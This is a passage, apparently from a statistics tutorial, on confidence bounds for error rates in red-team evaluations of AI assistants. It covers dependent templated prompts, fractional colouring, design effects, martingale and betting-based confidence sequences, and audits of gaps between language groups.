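A fractional colouring sometimes gives a smaller total than an ordinary colouring. Suppose a team writes five text fragments at random and builds five prompts, each from two neighbouring fragments, with the last prompt joining the fifth fragment to the first. Each prompt shares a fragment with two others, so the graph is a ring of five, which needs three colours. The ring has five pairs of unlinked prompts, and each prompt belongs to two of those pairs. If every pair gets a weight of 1/2, the weights covering each prompt add up to 1, and the total weight is 2.5.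 The smallest total that covers every test in this way is the fractional chromatic number, $\chi_f$.

Svante Janson used this number in 2004 to extend Hoeffding's inequality to dependent tests. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, state it for sums. For the error rate in $n$ tests, the two-sided version is

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\chi_f}\right).$$

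This is Hoeffding's inequality with $n/\chi_f$ in place of $n$. In group B, the ten variants of a template all depend on each other, so they need ten colours, and every template can reuse the same ten. The effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information, is therefore 20, and the half-width is 30.4 points.

The proof takes one more step than Hoeffding's. Give the first variant of every template one colour, the second variants another, and so on. Each colour then contains 20 independent tests, and the overall error rate is the average of the ten colours' rates $A_1,\dots,A_{10}$. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials:

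$$E\left[e^{s(\hat p-p)}\right]\le\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}E\left[e^{s(A_j-p)}\right]\le e^{s^2/(8\cdot 20)}.$$

The last step applies Hoeffding's lemma within each colour, and the rest of the argument is the same as for 20 independent tests. The colours can depend on each other in any way, so the bound holds even if all ten variants of a template always pass or fail together.

If the team wrote ten variants per template in every language, all three half-widths grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$:

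| Group | Tests | Templates | Half-width if independent | Half-width from Janson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 200 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 9.6 | 30.4 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 21.5 | 67.9 |

Group C's interval now runs from 0% to 78%, so we can infer almost nothing from its four errors about the error rate for the full list of templates.

Colouring also handles overlapping sources of dependence. Suppose ten people each wrote one variant of every template in group B, and the team wants a rate that would also hold for other writers. Two tests are then linked if they share a template or a writer. Each colour can cover at most ten tests, one per writer, so the graph needs 20 colours. The effective sample size falls to 10 and the half-width rises to 43 points. When a graph is too complicated to colour by hand, Zhang and Amini suggest using one plus the largest number of lines at any dot,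 which is never less than $\chi_f$. Here that gives 29 instead of 20, so the guarantee still holds but the interval is wider.

When the clusters are separate but unequal in size, it is better to merge each one into a single unit. For the nine-test example, Janson's bound is as wide as for 3 independent tests, and Zhang's refinement raises that number to 4. An earlier method, from *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), gives a tighter bound by merging dependent variables until the graph has no loops. Merging the triangle leaves seven independent units, one of which can move the total by 3 and the others by 1 each. The squares add up to 15, so the effective sample size is $9^2/15=5.4$. Merging would not help with the ten authors, because chains of shared templates and authors connect all 200 tests, so merging would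 leave only one unit.

### Averaging within templates

If the clusters are equal-sized and separate, an evaluator doesn't need the graph. Let $Y_k$ be the share of template $k$'s variants that failed. The 20 values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $n=20$ and again gives 30.4 points. *GYROval* quotes the same advice from Miller, to compute standard errors from each question's average score. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is a well-known mistake in ecology, where Hurlbert named it pseudoreplication.

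If some templates have more variants than others, the average of the $Y_k$ differs from the plain error rate because it gives every template equal weight. It estimates the chance of an error when someone picks a template at random and then a random variant of it.

Clopper–Pearson can't be applied to shares such as 0.3, but the evaluator can apply it to the number of templates with at least one failing variant. The average error rate can't exceed the chance that a template has a failure among its ten variants, so an upper limit on that chance is also an upper limit on the error rate. If all 200 variants had passed, the two-sided 95% limit would be 16.8%, compared with 30.4% from Hoeffding's inequality and 1.8% for 200 independent tests. If group B's 12 errors came from only two templates, the limit would be 31.7%, slightly below the 36.4% from averaging. If they came from 12 templates, it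 would be 81%. The evaluator must again choose the method before seeing the results.

### Several answers to one prompt

Repeated answers raise the same problem, and a 2023 evaluation shows how a report can confuse the units. In its July announcement, *Claude 2*, Anthropic said the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal red-team evaluation. Kaur examined the accompanying model card, which reports a held-out set of 328 prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The developers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all.

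If the prompts are independent, 4 out of 328 gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but Kaur notes that the card does not give the number of harmful answers, so nobody can calculate the rate per answer. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would divide a count of prompts by a count of answers. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so the answers to that prompt were clearly not 5 independent draws from the overall rate.

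We can still bound the rate per answer from what the developers disclosed. Suppose they flagged a prompt when at least one of its five answers was harmful. Then there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. The true rate per answer is also at least a fifth of the true rate per prompt and at most equal to it, so the interval for prompts implies 0.07% to 3.09% for answers. The upper limit, which matters most for a safety claim, is the same for prompts and answers.

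*A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (Birrell, 2026) may give a better guarantee. It extends McDiarmid's inequality to main variables $X_i$ that each come with several auxiliary variables $Y_{i,1},\dots,Y_{i,m}$, and assumes that all these variables are independent. The motivating case is a way of training image generators that combines each training image with many draws of random noise. In red-team tests, $X_i$ can be the prompt and $Y_{i,j}$ the random numbers that the system uses to choose the words of its $j$th answer. Answers to the same prompt are dependent, but the prompt and the random numbers are independent of each other, so the theorem applies if each answer comes from a fresh session and the team fixed the number of answers in advance. It does not apply to a conversation in which each attempt builds on the last.

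Even where Birrell's inequality fits, it offers little for right-or-wrong marks. It allows differences with no upper limit, but Birrell notes that the classical inequality has better constants when a fixed limit exists. Treating a prompt and all its answers as one unit gives a half-width of 7.5 points for 328 prompts, whether each has five answers or five thousand. Extra answers can reduce this only if the team knows something about the prompts, such as that none ever fails more than 20% of the time. The team could then adapt McDiarmid's proof to reveal each prompt first and then its answers one by one. With $n$ prompts and $m$ answers to each, revealing a prompt would change the expected failure rate by at most $0.2/n$, and revealing an answer would change it by at most $1/(nm)$. With five answers per prompt, the half-width would be 3.7 points. Red teams seldom know such a limit, because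 they are looking for prompts that fail more often.

### The design effect

Janson's bound allows for the worst case, in which all variants of a template succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians instead estimate how similar the variants are. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Kish's design effect from 1965 is the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under independent sampling. For clusters of size $m$, it is approximately

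$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is $n$ divided by the design effect. Kaur uses a correlation of 0.1 as an illustration, which for group B gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of 105. At $\rho=1$ the design effect is 10, and the effective size is 20, as in Janson's bound.

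| Correlation within templates | Design effect | Effective size of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

The two middle values come from real evaluations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, took 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.896, and correcting for it widened the half-width of a 95% interval from 1.2 points to 7.5. Three leading models that had seemed to differ could no longer be separated. The inflation can be greater when a sample includes both paraphrases and repeated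 answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that counting every row as independent would overstate the effective size of one of its samples more than a hundredfold.

So a correlation of 0.1 is an optimistic guess, and estimating the correlation takes many clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual cluster-adjusted standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. If a group has only one source, no method can estimate the variation between sources from that group's data. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a usual minimum and says that statistical tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. Group B, with 20 templates, and group C, with four, are both below that minimum.

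Pooling the groups can also overstate the correlation. *Who Gets Named* found a design effect of 5.35 when it pooled two language conditions and 3.83 when it calculated within each, because pooling counts a real difference between the languages as variation between prompts. When two models answer the same prompts, the correction may increase the estimated uncertainty in their difference when it should reduce it. A hard prompt is hard for both models, and pairing their answers removes that variation from the comparison.

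The design effect does not provide a guarantee even when $\rho$ is correct, because it corrects only the variance. Suppose 0.2% of templates always break the assistant, and each variant of the other templates has a 1.8% chance of doing so. The overall error rate is 2.0% and the correlation is about 0.1. A sample of 20 templates has a 4% chance of containing one that always works, and that template alone produces ten errors. The chance of seeing 12 or more errors in 200 tests, as in group B, is 3.4%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a chance of 0.2%. A nominal 95% interval based on that distribution would therefore lie entirely above the true rate more often than the nominal 2.5%.

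Hoeffding's formula gives 13.2 points with an effective sample size of 105, but using an effective size there is no better justified. Kaur likewise advises against using one in a Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs a whole number of independent tests. Kaur recommends reporting the interval for the nominal count next to one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each template has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. The model-based interval is a sensible way to describe typical uncertainty, but its coverage depends on the model being right.

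### Dependence that fades

A dependency graph records whether two tests may depend on each other, but not how strongly. If a team runs all 200 tests in one long session, each result may depend slightly on every earlier one, so the graph needs 200 colours. But the influence of an early test may fade quickly, and mixing coefficients measure how fast it fades.

The version of McDiarmid's inequality in *Concentration inequalities for dependent Random variables via the martingale method* compares two histories that are identical except for the result of test $i$. The coefficient $\bar\eta_{ij}$ is the largest difference this can make to the probability of any event involving tests $j$ to $n$. Adding up the coefficients for each test and taking the largest total gives

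$$\|\Delta_n\|_\infty=\max_i\left(1+\bar\eta_{i,i+1}+\dots+\bar\eta_{i,n}\right),$$

and for the error rate in $n$ tests the bound is

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-E[\hat p]|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\|\Delta_n\|_\infty^2}\right).$$

With independent tests the total is 1, but the exponent is still only a quarter of that in McDiarmid's inequality, so the half-width is twice as large as it needs to be. For a Markov chain, in which each result depends only on the one before, if changing the previous result changes the chance of an error by at most $\theta$, the total is at most $1/(1-\theta)$.

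Suppose the chance of an error in group B is 5% after a pass and 25% after an error. The long-run error rate is then 6.25%, $\theta$ is 0.2, and the total is at most 1.25. The half-width for 200 tests is 24 percentage points.

Esposito and Mondelli, whose method multiplies the independent-sample bound by a price for dependence, offer a less drastic choice than the worst-case ratio that failed in the coin example. They measure the price with the Hellinger integral $H_\alpha$, an average of the ratio between actual and independent probabilities after raising it to the power $\alpha$. For an error rate, their bound is

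$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2^{1/\beta}\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\beta}\right)H_\alpha^{1/\alpha},\qquad\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ moves the exponent closer to its value for independent tests but increases the penalty for dependence. In the Markov chain above, $\alpha=1.5$ is close to the best choice for 200 tests and gives the Esposito–Mondelli bound a half-width of about 20 points, compared with 24 for the bound from mixing coefficients. With 2,000 tests, the mixing bound is tighter, at 7.6 points compared with about 11.5. Because the penalty grows with every test, the Esposito–Mondelli half-width in this chain can never fall below about 8 points, however many tests the team runs.

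Both calculations assume that the chances of 5% and 25% are known. Zhang and Amini prefer graphs because such quantities are usually hard to determine, whereas it is often easy to check whether two tests could depend on each other. A spreadsheet of tests has no column for $\theta$, but a column listing each test's template is enough to colour the graph.

### Why adaptive collection leaves these bounds empty

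If a team may use any earlier result to choose any later test, every pair of tests may be dependent. The graph is then complete, with a line between every two dots, and needs as many colours as there are tests. Janson's effective sample size is 1, and the half-width is 136 points whether there are 40 tests or 40,000. Zhang and Amini note that a complete graph is a valid dependency graph for *any* set of variables, so it can't lead to a useful bound. Two runs have no line between them only if they start afresh and share nothing.

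Mixing coefficients don't give a useful bound when early results keep influencing later ones. Suppose the first result always shifts the probabilities of later results by at least 0.05, because the team remembers what it found. The total $\|\Delta_n\|_\infty$ is then at least 10.95 for 200 tests and 100.95 for 2,000. The half-width rises from at least 210 points to at least 613, because the total grows in proportion to $n$ while the benefit of more tests grows only with $\sqrt n$.

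The penalty in Esposito and Mondelli's bound can also outweigh the benefit. In the coin example, where one toss chose the template for all 40 tests, no choice of $\alpha$ gives a half-width below about 62 points. This is not especially loose, because the observed rate in that example always differs from its expected value by 50 points, and even a sharper inequality for the same target could not give a half-width below 50 points.

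## Bounds that hold while tests are chosen from earlier results

Those bounds fail partly because they target the expected value of the observed rate, which stays fixed while an adaptive search moves the observed rate away from it. The average conditional error rate changes with the search and rises when the team finds a weak spot. Bounds on this rate don't require independent tests, and some hold even when earlier results determine which group the team tests next and when it stops.

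### Subtracting each test's chance of error

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th test the team ran is an error and 0 if it is a pass, and let $p_i$ again be the chance of an error on that test given everything seen before it. The difference $Y_i-p_i$ then has an expected value of zero. If $p_i$ is 2%, for example, the difference is 0.98 for an error and −0.02 for a pass, so its expected value is $0.02\times0.98-0.98\times0.02=0$.

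To follow group C, we add up these differences for its tests and skip all the others:

$$S_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,(Y_i-p_i),\qquad N_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if the team assigned test $i$ to group C before seeing its outcome, and 0 otherwise, so $N_n$ is the number of tests in the group so far. A search might begin like this:

| Test | Group | Chance of error | Result | Change in $S$ | $S$ | $N$ |
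|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2% | Pass | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 3% | Error | 0 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 2% | Error | +0.98 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 | C | 18% | Pass | −0.18 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 5 | C | 18% | Pass | −0.18 | 0.60 | 4 |

Group C now has one error in four tests, an observed rate of 25%, while its average chance of error over those tests is 10%. The difference is 15 percentage points, or $0.60/4$. At any point in any search, $S_n/N_n$ is the observed rate minus the average conditional error rate. In a real search we don't know the $p_i$, so we can't calculate $S_n$, but we can still bound how large it is likely to get.

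The expected change in $S$ is zero no matter which group the team picks next or why. So $S$ is a martingale, and we haven't assumed that the tests are independent. This requires only that the team assign each test to a group before seeing its outcome. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) sets out the same order for evaluations that divide their cases into groups. The choice of group may use the whole history, but it must come before the outcome. The bounds no longer apply if an evaluator files half-English prompts under language C only when they fail. If each of these prompts has a 2% chance of failing, $S$ drifts upwards by about 0.02 per prompt.

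### Azuma–Hoeffding and the 40-test group

Hoeffding pointed out in 1963 that his inequality extends to martingales, and Kazuoki Azuma explored the extension in 1967, according to the history in Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers a martingale that starts at zero and whose $i$-th step, given the past, lies in an interval of length at most $c_i$. For a number of steps $n$ fixed in advance,

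$$\Pr\left(|S_n|\ge t\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right).$$

This is the second half of the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. The first half uses independence to show that each step is bounded. Independence isn't needed for that here, because $Y_i-p_i$ is either $-p_i$ or $1-p_i$, which differ by 1.

If the team decided in advance to run 2,240 tests, we can apply the inequality to all of them together. The half-width is 2.87 points, so the average conditional error rate over the whole search is between 0.5% and 6.3% with 95% confidence. This holds no matter how the team chose its prompts.

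The inequality gives no useful bound for group C alone. The team decides during the search which tests belong to the group, so any of the 2,240 tests could belong to it, and every $c_i$ has to be 1. The bound on $S$ is then 64.3, and dividing by the group's 40 tests gives a half-width of 161 percentage points. That is as bad as the first attempt with the mixed pool, and conditioning on the group's size, which fixed the problem there, doesn't work in an adaptive search.

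### A bound that grows only with the group's own tests

A better approach subtracts an allowance that increases only when the group receives a test. For a fixed number $\lambda>0$, let

$$L_n=\exp\left(\lambda S_n-\frac{\lambda^2N_n}{8}\right).$$

The process $L$ starts at 1. If the next test belongs to another group, $S$ and $N$ don't change, so neither does $L$. If the test belongs to group C, $L$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda(Y_i-p_i)}$ and divided by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. By Hoeffding's lemma, the expected value of the first factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, so the expected next value of $L$ is never more than its current value. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

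Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has a chance of at most $\delta$ of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$. For example, suppose a gambler brings one dollar to a casino where no game favours the player, and leaves on reaching 20 dollars. The gambler can't end with more than one dollar on average, so the chance of leaving with 20 is at most 5%. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment fixed in advance, while Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, including the one at which the team decides to stop.

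With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, $L$ stays below $1/\delta$ throughout the search. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda N$ gives

$$\frac{S}{N}<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda N}+\frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

Applying the argument to $-S$ covers the other side. For a two-sided 95% interval we allow $\delta=0.025$ on each side.

The team has to choose $\lambda$ before it sees any results. The best value for a group expected to reach $N^*$ tests is $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/N^*}$, which is 0.384 for 200 tests. If the group ends up larger or smaller than planned, the bound still holds but is wider than it could have been:

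| Tests in the group | Hoeffding, size fixed in advance | Adaptive, tuned for 200 tests | Adaptive, mixture over $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.5 | 28.8 | 26.6 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| 800 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

At exactly 200 tests, the adaptive bound is as tight as Hoeffding's. Howard and colleagues explain why with an inequality that David Blackwell published in 1997. It limits the chance that a martingale ever crosses a sloping straight line, and one such line meets Hoeffding's limit at the planned sample size. Blackwell's inequality gives the same probability as Hoeffding's but covers a crossing at any time, while Hoeffding's covers only one at the end. A team that finishes with the planned number of tests can therefore choose them adaptively without loosening its bound.

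The last column is for a team that can't predict the group's size. It averages $L$ over many values of $\lambda$, both positive and negative, like a gambler who divides a dollar among several strategies. The average is still a supermartingale. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $4/\rho$, the two-sided half-width is

$$\frac1N\sqrt{\frac{N+\rho}{2}\,\ln\left(\frac1\delta\sqrt{1+\frac N\rho}\right)},$$

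with $\delta=0.05$ covering both sides together. The table uses $\rho=25$. At 2,000 tests the mixture is much tighter than the bound tuned for 200, and it costs about one point at 200.

The same kind of count appears in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), which describes a system that releases a language model's answers only when they look safe enough, such as a hospital assistant that may get at most 5% of its released answers wrong. The uncertainty in the guarantee shrinks as the system releases more answers, but not in rounds where it withholds one. Likewise, in a red-team search, another thousand tests in language A do not narrow the interval for language C.

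### Looking after every test

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the target. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every test and stop for any reason. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of ever making a false claim is at most 5%, whereas the evaluator who kept checking a Clopper–Pearson limit was certain to make one eventually. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* presents such sequences as extensions of the Cramér–Chernoff method, which Hoeffding's inequality uses to get from an exponential average to a probability.

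Specialists have also overlooked the effect of repeated looks. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) examined methods that simulate a system to estimate how likely it is to reach some state. Most existing procedures simulate, calculate ordinary intervals, and simulate again if the result is not precise enough, using the full error allowance each time. Kueffner and colleagues point out that this invalidates the published proofs of correctness. Splitting the allowance between looks would fix the problem but make the intervals needlessly wide, because results at successive looks share most of their data. Their software, which uses confidence sequences along with other improvements, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

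### Betting against a candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take the gambling picture literally. For each candidate error rate $m$, a statistician starts with one unit of capital and bets against the claim that the true rate is $m$. After $n$ tests in the group, the capital is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^n\left(1+\lambda_i\,(Y_i-m)\right).$$

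The stake $\lambda_i$ is positive if the statistician expects a rate above $m$ and negative otherwise, and it must lie between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ so that the capital can't go below zero. It must also be predictable, meaning it can depend on past results but not on the coming one. If $m$ is the true rate, each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval consists of every candidate $m$ for which the capital is still below 20.

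For right-or-wrong marks there is a simple way to choose the stakes. Before each test, predict the chance of an error as

$$q=\frac{\text{errors so far}+1}{\text{tests so far}+2}$$

and stake $\lambda=(q-m)/(m(1-m))$. An error then multiplies the capital by $q/m$, and a pass multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-m)$. After $k$ errors in $n$ tests the capital is

$$K_n(m)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nk m^k(1-m)^{n-k}},$$

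whatever order the errors came in. With 4 errors in 40 tests, a bet against a rate of 35% has turned one unit into 97, so 35% is ruled out. A bet against 10% has shrunk to 0.12. The candidates that remain run from 1.2% to 31.2%. Hoeffding's fixed-size interval for the same counts was 0% to 31.5%, so even here betting does slightly better, and it also lets the team stop whenever it likes.

For partial scores, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend stakes that grow when past scores have varied little, capped so that a single test can reduce the capital by at most half or three-quarters. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were clearly narrower than Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein intervals when the scores varied little and were skewed.

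However, the game assumes that the true rate stays the same from test to test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let an adversary choose each new distribution after seeing the earlier results and the current stakes, but every distribution must have the same mean. They also prove that the capital is a martingale for every way of betting only if the mean is constant, so this assumption can't be dropped.

### Testing for a gap between two groups

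An evaluator may care less about either group's rate than about whether the assistant does worse in one language than in another. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built a test for such gaps. In each round the auditor takes one result from each group and multiplies the capital by

$$1+\lambda_i\left(Y_i^{C}-Y_i^{A}\right),$$

with a stake between −1/2 and 1/2 that an algorithm adjusts from past rounds. If the two groups have equal rates, the expected factor is 1, so the auditor can declare a gap at the 5% level when the capital reaches 20. Rounds in which both languages pass or both fail change nothing. At the maximum stake, the auditor would need eight rounds in which only language C failed, if there were none in which only language A did.

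The expected length of the audit grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap, so halving the gap makes the audit a little more than four times as long. If tiny gaps don't matter, the auditor can test whether the gap exceeds some tolerance, but this takes longer. For several groups, Chugg and colleagues play a separate game between each group and the next on the list, and raise the threshold in proportion to the number of games. Comparing neighbours is enough because if any two groups differ, at least one neighbouring pair must differ.

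The betting method was tested on models trained on credit, census and health-insurance data. The gap in mean predictions between groups was about 3 points for credit and 6 for insurance. The comparison was a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Rerunning the permutation test on each new batch without correcting for the repeats sometimes found real gaps sooner than betting did, but also raised far too many false alarms. Halving the error allowance at each batch controlled the false alarms but generally took longer than betting to find a real gap.

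In another experiment on the census data, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds. Every test took longer to detect the unfairness. The betting test stayed within its error allowance, but the corrected permutation test exceeded its allowance in a noticeable share of cases, because its shuffling is valid only if early and late results are interchangeable.

When results from the two groups arrive at different times, Chugg and colleagues wait for both and bet on the average of any results that have piled up. This variant is safe if the arrival times don't depend on the results, but a red team could break that condition. Suppose it tests language C until it finds an error and only then tests language A. If both languages have a true error rate of 10%, the observed error rate for language C will average 25.6%, as in the earlier example of stopping at the first error. The auditor's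 capital would tend to grow even though there is no gap. Running one test from each language in every round avoids this.

### Using the fact that errors are rare

The bounds based on $\lambda^2/8$ allow for the worst-case variance, as Hoeffding's does. David Freedman's inequality from 1975, which Howard and colleagues also cover, replaces the number of tests with the accumulated conditional variance $V=\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. For any $x,v>0$,

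$$\Pr\left(S\ge x\text{ at some time when }V\le v\right)\le\left(\frac{v}{x+v}\right)^{x+v}e^x.$$

If a team knew that each of the 200 tests in group B had at most a 6% chance of failing, $V$ could be at most 11.3, and the half-width would fall from 9.6 points to 5.1. Teams don't know this beforehand, because they run the tests to find out how likely failures are.

In *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, Chugg and Ramdas (2025) estimate the variability from the data, and their intervals cover the average conditional error rate even when it changes. In one of their simulations, each observation had an 80% chance of being 1 for the first tenth of the run and a 20% chance after that. Their interval tracked the running average as it fell, but a closed-form interval from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which assumes a constant rate, did not.

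This method suits partial scores better than rare errors. It compares each result with a prediction made from earlier ones, and gives a miss of size $d$ a penalty of $-\ln(1-d)-d$. For small misses this is close to $d^2/2$, the penalty in an ideal variance-based bound. But an error when the prediction was 3% is a miss of 0.97, and its penalty is 2.54, whereas $d^2/2$ would be 0.47. With the recommended settings and errors spread evenly through the search, the half-widths are about 2.7 points for group A, 11 for group B and 35 for group C. Only group A's is narrower than the mixture bound's.

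### No errors in an adaptive search

For a group with no errors at all, there is an exact adaptive bound, and its proof takes only a few lines. Start with one unit of capital. After each test in the group, divide the capital by $1-p_i$ if the test passed, and set it to zero if the test was an error:

$$W_n=\prod_{i\le n,\;A_i=1}\frac{1-Y_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A pass has probability $1-p_i$, so the expected factor is $(1-p_i)\times\frac{1}{1-p_i}+p_i\times0=1$, and $W$ is a martingale. (If some $p_i$ is 100%, an error is certain, and we set the capital to zero straight away.) By Ville's inequality, $W$ stays below $1/\delta$ throughout the search with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the group has had $N$ tests and no errors, this means that

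$$\prod_{i}(1-p_i)>\delta,$$

where the product runs over the group's tests.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means now brings in the average. It implies that the product of $N$ non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power $N$. Writing $\bar p$ for the average conditional error rate,

$$\delta<\prod_i(1-p_i)\le(1-\bar p)^N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\bar p<1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

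If no errors have been found, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 7.2% after 40 tests and 1.5% after 200. These are the same one-sided limits that Clopper–Pearson gave for independent tests with a fixed sample size, so choosing every test and the stopping time based on earlier results does not loosen these limits. Covering several groups at once still requires the union bound.

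The 5% is the chance that, at some point in the search, the record is clean and the average conditional error rate is at or above the limit. The share of clean records whose limit is wrong could be higher. If a team searched only systems that fail 20% of the time, it would very rarely see 40 passes in a row, but the 7.2% limit would be wrong every time it did.

The argument also extends to groups with a few errors. Instead of dropping to zero, the capital can merely shrink after each error. Let $k$ be the number of errors and choose any $\theta\neq0$ in advance. The same two steps show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

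$$\frac{e^{\theta k}}{\left(1+\bar p\,(e^\theta-1)\right)^N}<\frac1\delta$$

throughout the search. Negative values of $\theta$ give upper limits on $\bar p$, and positive values give lower limits. Letting $\theta$ fall towards minus infinity recovers the bound for a clean record.

A team that expected about 4 errors in 40 tests might choose $\theta=-1.2$ for the upper limit and $\theta=1.8$ for the lower one. With 2.5% allowed on each side, the interval for group C is then 1.8% to 27.4%. If the tests found no errors, the upper limit would be 12.6%, compared with 8.8% for a team that had chosen $\theta$ solely for the case of no errors.

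| Group | Clopper–Pearson, size fixed in advance | Betting, constant rate | Count bound, changing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3–3.8% | 1.7–4.7% | 2.1–4.2% |
| B | 3.1–10.2% | 1.8–13.7% | 2.5–11.6% |
| C | 2.8–23.7% | 1.2–31.2% | 1.8–27.4% |

The last column looks better than the betting column, even though its bounds require weaker assumptions, because its figures are for a team that guessed roughly the right counts in advance and set $\theta$ accordingly. The betting strategy had to estimate the rate as results came in. Each interval has its own 5% risk, as in the earlier table for single groups.

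### Fresh draws or adapted inputs

What these intervals say about the assistant depends on how the team chose inputs *within* each group.

Suppose first that the team keeps a fixed list of prompts for each language, draws from it at random with replacement, and uses earlier results only to choose the next language and when to stop. Given the past results and the chosen language, every test in language C then has the same chance of an error, so every $p_i$ equals the fixed group rate and all of the adaptive bounds hold for that rate. The observed rate is still biased, as Nie and colleagues showed, but the intervals remain valid despite the bias. Because the group rate is fixed, the team can also keep only the rates that every interval so far has included. If the team draws without replacement from a short list, the chance of an error shifts slightly with each draw, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas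 provide a separate version for that case.

Hait analyses evaluations of this kind and calculates how much precision is lost by computing a separate interval for each group. If an evaluator only wants a weighted average over $J$ groups, it is enough to draw tests in proportion to the weights and pool them into one confidence sequence. In a symmetric example with equal weights, combining separate intervals instead makes the interval for the average at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide. With three languages that is a factor of about 1.7, so separate intervals are worthwhile only if someone needs the results for each language.

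Earlier results can also shape the prompts. *CART* (2026) describes an automated search that starts broadly, follows up weaknesses as they appear, and varies later probes to avoid just repeating the same wording. For every system with a baseline, it found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did. The researchers add that their results do not estimate failure rates in real deployment. In such a search, the $p_i$ change with the team's discoveries. The mixture bound, the Chugg–Ramdas intervals and the count bounds still cover the average conditional error rate, but they no longer bound the fixed group rate. The betting intervals for a constant rate are not guaranteed to cover either rate.

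When the coin picks one template for all 40 tests, the two targets can be far apart. If it picks the harmless template, the first test had a 50% chance of failing and the other 39 had none, so the average conditional error rate is 1.25%. No test fails, and the limit of 7.2% is correct for that average. But the fixed group rate is 50%, so anyone who read 7.2% as a limit on it would be badly wrong, and this would happen in half of all searches. Betting doesn't help, since the capital against a constant rate of 50% would have grown to about 27 billion. If the team tossed the coin again before every test, each $p_i$ would be 50% and the same bounds would cover the fixed group rate.

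How informative the average conditional error rate is also depends on what we count as "seen before" a test. Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and we count the prompt itself as seen. Each $p_i$ is then 0% or 100%, so the average equals the observed rate exactly, and the interval is correct but adds no information. The interval is more informative if we count only what was known just before the team's last random choice, such as drawing a topic to put into a template. It then describes how often that template fails across topics. The log has to record that the topic was drawn at random, because if a person picks it by instinct, there is no distribution of topics over which to define the rate.

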